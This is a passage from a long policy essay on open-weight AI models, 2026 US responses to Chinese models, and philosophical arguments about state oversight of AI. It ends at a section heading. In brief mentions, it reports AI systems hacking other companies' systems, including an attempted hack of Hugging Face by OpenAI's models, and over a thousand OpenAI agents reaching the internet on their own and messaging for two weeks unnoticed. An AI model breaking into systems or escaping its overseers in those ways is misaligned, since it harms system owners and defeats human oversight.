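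None of the first companies to sign the open-weights letter sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, joined over the weekend, Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Amazon and SpaceX had signed by August, and Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

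Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in a post on the company's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

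Advocates of open models worry about mandatory testing even when nobody proposes a ban. In 2023 Howard objected that an open model can never offer the same safety guarantees as a closed one, because anyone can retrain it. A strict enough test would therefore keep powerful models closed. Amodei thinks new training methods may make open models safer, and he would use test results to judge whether they pose a greater risk.

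The administration soon backed away from a ban and focused instead on making American models more competitive. On 4 August officials told American companies that the testing framework's exemption for open-weight models also covered Chinese ones, a decision that The Straits Times described as a setback for Amodei. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. The resulting arrangement is odd from a safety point of view, because the government gets early access to closed models, which their developers could still withdraw, but not to open ones, which nobody can recall. Government testers can still examine open models on their own initiative, as they did with Kimi K3.

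Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by 15 October the US government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation, although Zhipu was already on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Zhou described the response as a mix of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors.

Pressure for tougher action grew again in November. Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Officials also discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Dean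 Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, had predicted in July that officials would create "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". Such a policy leaves the weights online but keeps many companies from using them, and courts have little to review because it relies more on warnings than on orders.

In early December the United States still had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models. Its newest restriction, a rule that took effect on 19 November, limits Chinese companies' access to American chips in overseas data centres.

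### Who stood to gain

Companies on both sides of the July dispute had money at stake. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called it a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and said it was mostly about money and market power. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and Google and Nvidia also publish their own. DoorDash, which signed the letter, routes some internal tasks through Kimi. Many signatories also wanted to curb the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

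OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares to the public while cheaper Chinese models put pressure on their prices. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that both companies privately lobbied for restrictions on Chinese models, even though OpenAI signed the letter. OpenAI told the newspaper that both open and closed models have a role and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework. Anthropic declined to comment, but Amodei wrote in his post that protecting American AI companies from competition was never his goal.

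The argument from principle also has advocates with a stake in the outcome. Konwinski (2026) warned in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a company controlling access to the frontier can begin to see itself as the technology's governor, and that "good intentions are not a governance system". Andy Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which both signed the letter.

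This doesn't refute the arguments, but it complicates the claim that open weights check state power. The officials who considered a ban backed down after some of the world's largest companies lobbied them. If Microsoft and Google had wanted a ban, people who had downloaded Kimi K3 would have kept their files, but many would have struggled to find a server to run them on.

### How far open models trail, and who misuses them

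Open models offer little protection if they are much weaker than the ones governments and companies keep to themselves, but as they improve, they also become more useful to criminals. Most estimates put open models three to eight months behind closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026, and in July judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model about six months older. Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was six months behind and thought the gap was at least four. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* cites an average gap of about three months, from the research group Epoch AI.

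The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 shows how much a few months can matter. One part used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks. The other simulated a 32-step attack on an undefended company network. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities.

| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
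|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Vulnerabilities that gave full control (of 41) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack (of 32) | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the entire network attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not block the testers' requests, so nobody had to remove them.

Chinese developers soon did better. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Five months is within the British institute's range, so this was not a sudden leap, but abilities Anthropic thought too dangerous to release in April were available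 by autumn to anyone with enough computing power. The committee added that someone could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of compute. Security experts told CyberScoop that low-level criminals who lack technical skill would be among those who benefit most from widely available AI tools.

A series of attacks in South Korea is some evidence of such misuse. From late September 2026, attackers breached seven financial firms and exposed information on more than 67,000 people, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike, another signatory of the open letter, found that an attacker had used ARTEX, an open-source hacking tool, mainly with a model from DeepSeek. The attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the closed model Grok 4.6 in separate sessions, according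 to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026).

The attacker probably reached the DeepSeek model through a reseller or proxy, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*. The case is therefore more relevant to cheap AI services in general than to private copies. Researchers could reconstruct the attacks because the attacker had left directories of session records open on the internet. A more careful criminal running a private copy would have left them much less evidence.

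Open models have also helped defenders. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used open-weight models to help fight off an attempted hack by OpenAI's models. Defenders may fare worse in biology, Amodei's main example. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while building a defence would take years even in the best case. Software companies can often fix a flaw much faster. Amodei does not claim that attackers will always benefit more, but he objects to the confident claim in the letter that defenders will.

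Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that enforcing a ban would be futile and recommends preparing now for powerful models without guardrails. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. *Beyond the Binary* proposes letting developers release more capable models openly if they can show that doing so is safe. This compromise would leave most open models alone, but someone would have to judge the evidence, and Howard feared that kind of authority.

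### Governments, censorship and chips

A police ministry can download an open model as easily as a dissident can, and it usually has more computers to run it on. Reuters reported in September that an American government website used a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations. That use was benign, but a secret police force could use the same kind of model on intercepted messages. Open weights may help citizens match the state's software, but the state still has more cameras, records and armed officers. Amodei's greatest fear is a model that China trains in secret for its army and security ministry, and he considers openness irrelevant to that threat.

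Models trained under censorship may also spread it abroad. In June, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned that Chinese models' ideological alignment with the Communist Party was deepening with every release. Semafor counters that users can remove mandated propaganda along with the other guardrails. But users would have to notice the propaganda first, and a company that only wants a cheap customer service agent has little reason to look for it.

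Chips are a more immediate constraint on open models. Howard expected limits on compute to fail because people could pool their gaming computers over the internet to train a model, but the leading open models have come from a few companies with access to large clusters. Moonshot, for example, has an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times. By restricting chips, a government may be able to delay the successor to Kimi K3 even if it cannot recall K3 itself.

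The November rule attempts to do that by requiring licences for some overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some operators already doing so must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. That person thought Kimi K4 might not appear until around mid-2027.

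Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is also late, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Anthropic says it has observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns. If its account is right, some of the open models meant to free users from closed developers still depend on those developers' work. But the predictions of delays come from anonymous sources, and Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late November.

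Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its processors instead. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, Washington will have less control over the supply of open models, but their developers will depend more on Beijing. American open models include Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam, but the House committees concluded that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want.

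## The case that state oversight protects freedom

Open models give as many people as possible access to AI. Supporters of state oversight worry that some of those people could cause a catastrophe, and that a few companies will hold the strongest models if governments do nothing. They make three arguments: that people who live under the threat of mass killing are not free, that private companies can be tyrants too, and that governments act far more harshly after a disaster than before one.

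### Bostrom's urn of inventions

The idea that liberty needs security is at least as old as Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people with no common power over them live in constant fear. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether new technology could leave ordinary states too weak to provide that security.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do some harm or bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks luck, rather than caution, explains why nobody has drawn one yet, and nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn.

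Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and it turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough. No government could have kept the secret for long or removed all the glass, and some people would have destroyed cities for ransom, out of malice or just to see what would happen. In his optimistic version, states survive by raiding homes, paying informants and executing people on the spot for possessing banned materials.

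The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Put more exactly, if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain abilities that make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop a person or small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes.
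- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is more than double the share of humanity killed by both world wars and the 1918 flu combined.

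He argues that weaker measures would not prevent attacks if nuclear bombs were easy to make. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die, and controls on materials fail when the materials are everywhere. Even halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because the other half could still act. That leaves "preventive policing", in which the state watches people closely enough to catch anyone who starts preparing an attack.

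Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send data to AI systems. When the software detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the recording and can send the police or a drone. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system would take less than 1% of world output. Some dangers would also require a global authority that could force reluctant states to monitor their citizens.

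Bostrom thinks nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true. He also does not recommend the tags all things considered. He writes that protection against black balls is one reason to build such powers, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

A frontier model could matter to this argument without being a black ball itself if it gave an untrained person the skill to make a pandemic virus, as Amodei fears. For dangers in biology, Bostrom suggests a more modest remedy, in which a few closely monitored providers would sell DNA synthesis as a service so that not everyone could buy a machine. Supporters of AI oversight can similarly argue for restricting a few developers to avoid watching everybody.

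*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the hypothesis supports universal surveillance only if one also assumes that surveillance is the best way to reduce the risk. With AI, overseeing developers may work better than surveillance, but only while dangerous abilities are limited to a few companies that keep their weights private.

### Power that nobody voted for

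Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has made the private-power argument most bluntly. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he asked whether Americans are comfortable with a few of the world's richest men shaping humanity's future without democratic oversight. He worried that the owners of AI might be able to see every phone call, email and search, and quoted Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, who predicted that constant recording would keep citizens "on their best behavior".

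In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Casar warned that superintelligence could endanger Americans' "security, freedom, and lives", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

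Amodei runs one of the companies that Sanders wants to restrain, yet he shares part of this fear. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) cites the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as cases in which companies captured the state or began to act like one. He worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have sole control of AI.

American law gives people fewer protections against a company than against the state. The First Amendment and the constitutional right to due process bind governments, so a user whose account a company closes generally has to rely on contract or consumer law. Voters also cannot remove a chief executive. But a company cannot imprison its critics, and an unhappy customer can usually go to a competitor. The case for state oversight is therefore strongest when only a few companies can supply something that everyone needs.

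*Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) describes an August 2026 post in which Amodei wrote that AI tends to concentrate power because models improve as developers spend more resources on them. He thought open weights would help a little but would mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips. If he is right, power will not be widely distributed if governments leave AI alone.

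A stronger government would not necessarily disperse power, because officials might ally with the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sanders's earlier proposal for the government to own half of the large AI companies would increase public control, but it would also give the state a financial interest in their success.

### Rules made before a disaster

Bostrom also worries about when governments would act. In his scenario where nuclear bombs are easy to make, he expects that after losing a few cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A well-intentioned surveillance system a government builds in calmer times might therefore reduce the risk of totalitarianism, if it makes a worse system unnecessary later.

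American history supports the premise that crises lead to harsh government responses. Ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt signed the order under which the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from their homes. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, about six weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001. Those attacks killed almost 3,000 people, a tiny fraction of the deaths that Bostrom's definition of devastation requires, so an AI disaster would not need to threaten civilisation to produce a harsh response.

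This argument gives libertarians who cite Higgs's ratchet, and so expect crises to enlarge the state, a reason to accept a narrow rule that would prevent a crisis.

But rules that a government makes in advance may not prevent the disaster or restrain the response. Airports were already screening passengers before the September 11 attacks, for example. A surveillance system built in calmer times could also give frightened officials a more powerful tool, and Bostrom admits that building a system capable of "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way. His argument for acting in advance is more convincing for tests of dangerous models, which could make a disaster less likely without giving the police a new way to watch people.

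### Why Amodei changed his position

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly supported disclosure laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require AI developers to publish safety information. Amodei explains in his June essay that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the main risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He says Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary policies, where requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the effort. A company can revise its own policy much more easily than Congress can revise a law.

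He concluded from Mythos Preview that disclosure was no longer enough. He thought the model's cyber abilities proved that AI models matter to national security, and he expected biological risks and perhaps serious loss of control to follow. He now wants AI regulation to resemble the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Outside testers would examine the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

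Amodei wants to confine this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. That answers part of the libertarian objection, but the essay does not specify the protections. He also wrote that the most powerful systems may eventually need controls closer to those on nuclear materials, although he opposed adopting them now. Readers of Higgs will notice that he is already considering a further expansion of state power. Even his immediate proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

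The same essay asks for new limits on the state. Amodei calls excessive state power "the road to tyranny" and fears armies of drones that would obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. He would:

- make autonomous weapons answer to courts, legislatures and senior officers
- ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country
- stop the government from getting around privacy protections by buying people's data from private companies
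- give anyone facing legal or regulatory action access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

He also thinks AI companies need more internal checks than other businesses. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Sanders would presumably reply that the public doesn't elect the trustees.

### Who gains from the rules

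The economist George Stigler thought that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it to their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this theory of regulatory capture to AI, where companies know far more than regulators and a few companies have most of the resources.

Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, made the same charge against Amodei's essay in *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He compared Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process so expensive that cheap generic drugs never reach the market. He argued that Anthropic can afford tests and compliance staff, but a ten-person start-up can't. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has long accused Amodei of pursuing regulatory capture. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too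 powerful to distribute", while Sacks's side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, its framework would apply to a developer of very large models only if the company's annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Miller's ten-person start-up would almost certainly be exempt, but a challenger that grew large enough to compete with Anthropic would be covered, and by then the established companies would have had years to get to know the regulators.

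The R Street Institute applies the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI regulation. The theory is named after the preachers and illegal liquor sellers who both benefited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. In the institute's version, AI safety advocates are the Baptists. Anthropic could profit from AI safety laws even if Amodei believes everything he writes about risk.

Companies can also capture policy by preventing regulation. The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* worried mainly that industry influence would produce no rules, weak rules or rules with the wrong priorities. Unlike Sacks, Sanders wants stronger oversight so that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" cannot write their own rules, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026).

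Jeremy Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules that large chains probably find easier to follow. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and an industry with only a handful of leading firms has less competition to lose. The regulatory capture objection is a good reason to exempt small developers and to keep companies from choosing lenient testers. It is a weaker reason to have no rules, because the largest companies can also benefit from that.

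### Whether the risks are exaggerated

The economist Bryan Caplan contributed a chapter to Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), but admitted on Econlib (2008) that the book had not scared him. Of the dangers it covers, including AI, only nuclear war worried him. In November 2025, after Anthropic warned about a cyberattack that used AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people who wanted regulatory capture were scaring everyone with "dubious studies" to restrict open models, Fortune reported. Others accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

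Events in 2026 have made it harder to dismiss the warnings as a sales technique. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all acknowledged that their AI hacked into other companies' systems. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office also cites an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found their own way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover. In August, OpenAI said its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety framework.

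None of these incidents comes close to killing 15% of humanity. They are strong evidence that AI can seriously damage computer systems, but a man-made pandemic is still a forecast. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Bostrom also warned in a 2023 interview of a small chance that people would become so afraid of AI that they never built artificial general intelligence, which he would consider tragic.

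### Caplan on world government

Caplan's chapter, "The Totalitarian Threat", makes the most serious objection to Bostrom's remedy. He argues that succession kept the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century from lasting longer. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but the leaders who followed them were less committed to terror. Caplan thinks this happened largely because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off from those countries, but then it would fall behind them economically and militarily.

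A totalitarian world government would not have this problem, because there would be no freer country to envy and no rival to keep up with. Caplan therefore regards movement towards world government as the most dangerous political development, and fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday could be used to justify it. He estimated a 5% chance that such a tyranny would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate dropped to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and rose to 25% if only one country remained. He admitted that these figures involved a lot of guesswork. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, a later overview, the path to such a regime involves several unlikely steps.

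Bostrom's plan is vulnerable to this objection because, for the worst black balls, it requires every country to watch its citizens. He writes that a country that refused, even to protect privacy, would be like a failed state that shelters terrorists. Caplan thinks tyrannies eventually weaken because there are free countries next door. Bostrom concedes that a world government in the wrong hands might end political progress for good. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the surveillance system, though he does not claim to know whether this would work.

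Their disagreement depends heavily on probabilities. By Caplan's estimates, uniting the world under one government adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of lasting tyranny, compared with keeping today's number of countries. Someone who thought such tyranny just as bad as the devastation Bostrom describes would support unification only if it reduced the chance of devastation by more than 25 points. Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without drastic action, but he doubts the people who say it is.

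Caplan's objection has less force against a national testing agency. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate their AI policies but keep full authority over their own affairs, so a country with different rules could still show that they work. A worldwide ban on superintelligence, which Sanders wants the United States to pursue, comes closer to what Caplan feared, because it could fail if one capable country ignored it. Caplan's general advice on new technology was to leave individuals free and scrutinise governments heavily. Amodei's proposed limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons follow the advice about governments, but his proposal to let the government block releases goes against leaving individuals free.

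### If catastrophe is unlikely

Bostrom's argument is much weaker if catastrophic risk turns out to be small, since he ties its strength to the probability of a black ball. The argument about emergency rule depends somewhat less on that risk, because a single terrible attack could frighten a country into harsh laws without endangering civilisation. But if AI never enables such an attack, there will be no emergency to prevent.

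Only the argument about private power still holds in full. It depends on how few companies control AI and how much everyone else relies on them, and even a harmless technology can make its owners very powerful. But it supports different laws from the ones Amodei proposes. Testing whether a model can design a virus does not help a critic whose account the company has closed, or a voter whose chatbot quietly favours one candidate. Competition law, privacy law and a duty to treat customers equally would address those problems more directly. Open models might too, but a strict testing regime could keep them off the market.

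## The case for binding the government as well as the companies

Amodei wants officials to have the power to block dangerous models. He also wants protections against arbitrary decisions, but in his essay he leaves their design to others. Dean Ball, Anton Leicht and Juan Londoño are mainly concerned with those protections. They differ on how much control the state should have over AI, but all three think the United States government already exercises a good deal of control without a law that defines when it may act or what it must explain. Without such a law, a government can punish a company it dislikes while telling the public that it does not regulate AI.

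### Ball's country without a drug regulator

Ball used to work for the administration he criticises. He was a senior policy adviser on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and co-wrote the administration's AI Action Plan, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). In June 2026, days after the government forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, he published *Leviathan Waking* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

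The essay opens with an imaginary United States that has a large drug industry but no Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Some officials boast that their country, unlike others, does not license drugs. A company that has annoyed them for years by asking for stricter rules then announces a cancer cure that kills at slightly above the curative dose. The government invites drug makers to show it their safety data before release but insists that this is voluntary. The company takes the officials at their word, skips the review and releases the drug. When a handful of patients are hospitalized, the government bans the drug indefinitely. Nobody can tell whether it wants the company to fix this side effect, eliminate all side effects or apologize.

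Ball thinks something similar happened to Anthropic. The executive order of 2 June disclaimed mandatory licensing, and the voluntary testing programme did not exist yet, so the company formally needed no one's permission to release Fable. In practice, he wrote, frontier developers now need "an explicit green light". He also faulted Anthropic for not being more careful with a government it had antagonised. He found the episode hard to analyse because he had "no text for me to draw on, and no actual policy to criticize".

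The parable helps explain how officials can excuse arbitrary control of AI by claiming not to regulate it. Officials who deny that they license anything have no reason to publish the grounds for refusing a licence or to set up an appeal. By contrast, Congress has listed the reasons for which the real FDA may reject a drug, the agency must explain a rejection in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then in court. Ball does not want an FDA for AI, but he wants Congress to pass a law that puts "real guardrails on both industry and government".

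Ball wants such a law to separate two kinds of question, an idea he takes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Elected politicians would decide how much catastrophic risk to accept and what counts as unfair conduct by a developer. Competing private bodies, under public supervision, would work out the technical details. For example, Ball thinks politicians can judge whether a company may secretly give some users worse answers, but he does not trust busy generalists with a grudge against the company to judge how serious a jailbreak is. If developers could choose which body examines them, they would probably prefer a lenient one, so much would depend on the officials who supervise these bodies.

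*AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, the International Center for Law & Economics' reply to an earlier post by Ball, objected that people debate "AI" as a single thing, when a rule ought to target the point where a particular risk arises. A statute written for AI in general could leave officials with as much discretion as they have now.

Ball's interests have changed since he wrote the essay. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported on 18 June that he would lead a new team at OpenAI on its frontier policy and internal governance. In July, Ball predicted that officials would discourage the use of Chinese models by creating regulatory risk, and David Sacks asked whether he was advocating regulatory capture. Ball replied that he was not recommending "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's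 Dean Ball* (2026). Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, called him the AI industry's "village idiot". Axios thought the quarrel could bring more government scrutiny of OpenAI, the kind of risk Ball had described in June.

### Thresholds, reasons and appeals

Michael is also vice chair of the White House's "Super Intelligence Task Force". He has said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate". Londoño, who had welcomed the September accord as a form of self-regulation, took this as a warning in an October article for the Cato Institute.

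Londoño pointed out that companies have taken on more and more commitments in 2026, while the government has taken on almost none. No agency is clearly responsible for judging whether a company has kept its promises, and no threshold defines a breach. The executive can declare a model dangerous without publishing its reasons, and the company has no procedure for appealing. He argued that a nominally voluntary agreement may be another case of jawboning if officials can impose penalties that weren't listed in advance.

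Londoño worries most about speech. The Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. It also intends to pursue AI companies whose models are ideologically biased, on the theory that such bias is a deceptive business practice. A company under investigation for a security failure may therefore wonder whether changing its model's politics would help. He fears that any president could punish companies for "woke" or "biased" answers and call it a safety measure.

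His claim that a company cannot go to court goes too far. Anthropic sued over its supply-chain designation, and a company can still bring a constitutional challenge to an export control. But judges have no criteria against which to test a decision, and a company that suspects retaliation has to prove it without seeing the government's reasons. Publishing those reasons would help companies even if Congress changed nothing else about export controls.

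### Leicht on dividing control

Londoño and Ball want to limit what the executive does with its power over AI. Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects that power to grow whatever they write. Leicht, in *Locked Down* (August 2026), called his attitude "optimistic fatalism". His reasons for the fatalism are:

- States have repeatedly taken control of technologies that threatened their monopoly on violence, from tanks and missiles to supercomputers.
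- Developers can only offer assurances about probability, such as that users will not find many jailbreaks. Intelligence officials and anxious politicians want more than that.
- Modern states are much stronger than those that failed to contain the printing press, and AI depends on expensive data centres and chips that they can control.
- A government that controls the best AI could use it to monitor chips and watch for rival projects, which would make its control last.

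Leicht acknowledges that states have failed to control technology before, as when the American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the "Crypto Wars". He attributes that failure to encryption being much harder to control than a data centre. By the same reasoning, his forecast is less certain for small open models, which need far less equipment.

His optimism depends on control being divided between intelligence services and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. None of these divisions was very strong in the United States in late 2026. The director of the NSA decides which models the June order covers, and the director of national intelligence leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Congress could take some of that power back, but Leicht said in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that politicians who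 want to act on AI "don't really know just yet" what to do.

Outside bodies may not stay independent of the government either. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published in June by the British defence think tank RUSI, observed that independent evaluators were already leaning towards national security institutions and would need more access as models became more sophisticated. An evaluator who depends on officials for access will find it harder to contradict them. This is also a problem for Ball's proposal. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht agreed with Ball's general vision but argued that private governance has limits once AI becomes a national security matter.

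### The narrow corridor

The best-known theory behind this position comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) plots countries by the power of their state and the power of their society. Where the state is far stronger than society, a "despotic Leviathan" suppresses people's freedoms. Where the state is too weak, an "absent Leviathan" cannot keep order or protect rights. Liberty survives in a narrow corridor between them, where society is strong enough to restrain a capable state.

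In a country in the corridor, the state and society can grow stronger together. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. On this view, courts and public rules let people trust a government with more power than they otherwise would, so they do not necessarily make it less able to deal with dangerous AI.

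In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the theory to artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds humans on all decision-making tasks. They argue that the corridor is narrow because states and social groups both keep trying to expand their power, new technology can suddenly favour either, and each country's balance depends on its own history, so one country cannot simply copy another's institutions.

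They think AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. Software that monitors every camera continuously could let the state punish minor offences that the police used to overlook. Their example is Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. American regulators made Tesla recall it in 2022, although police rarely enforce that rule so strictly against people. AI could also weaken the state. People could use it to build opaque financial structures or false identities, and billions of AI agents could produce more activity than officials can follow. A state that lost control like this would struggle to protect anyone's rights.

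The theory is easier to illustrate than to test. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used AI models to score countries' state and social power from 0 to 10 for each period between 1789 and 2020. In its example for Britain in 1829–1838, Claude Opus 4.8 listed growing newspapers and industrial towns as strengthening society, but it also cited Acemoglu and Robinson's view that Britain was in the corridor in this era. Because the model's training had already exposed it to their view, its scores provide little independent support for that view.

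The graph also has no obvious place for a frontier developer. Anthropic and OpenAI are outside the state, but giving them more power does not necessarily give their customers any more say. Bullock and colleagues count very powerful non-state actors as a possible threat to free government. One can still use the theory to judge a measure by whether it gives people outside the state a new way to check the officials it empowers, and the June order does not.

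### What European law forbids the state

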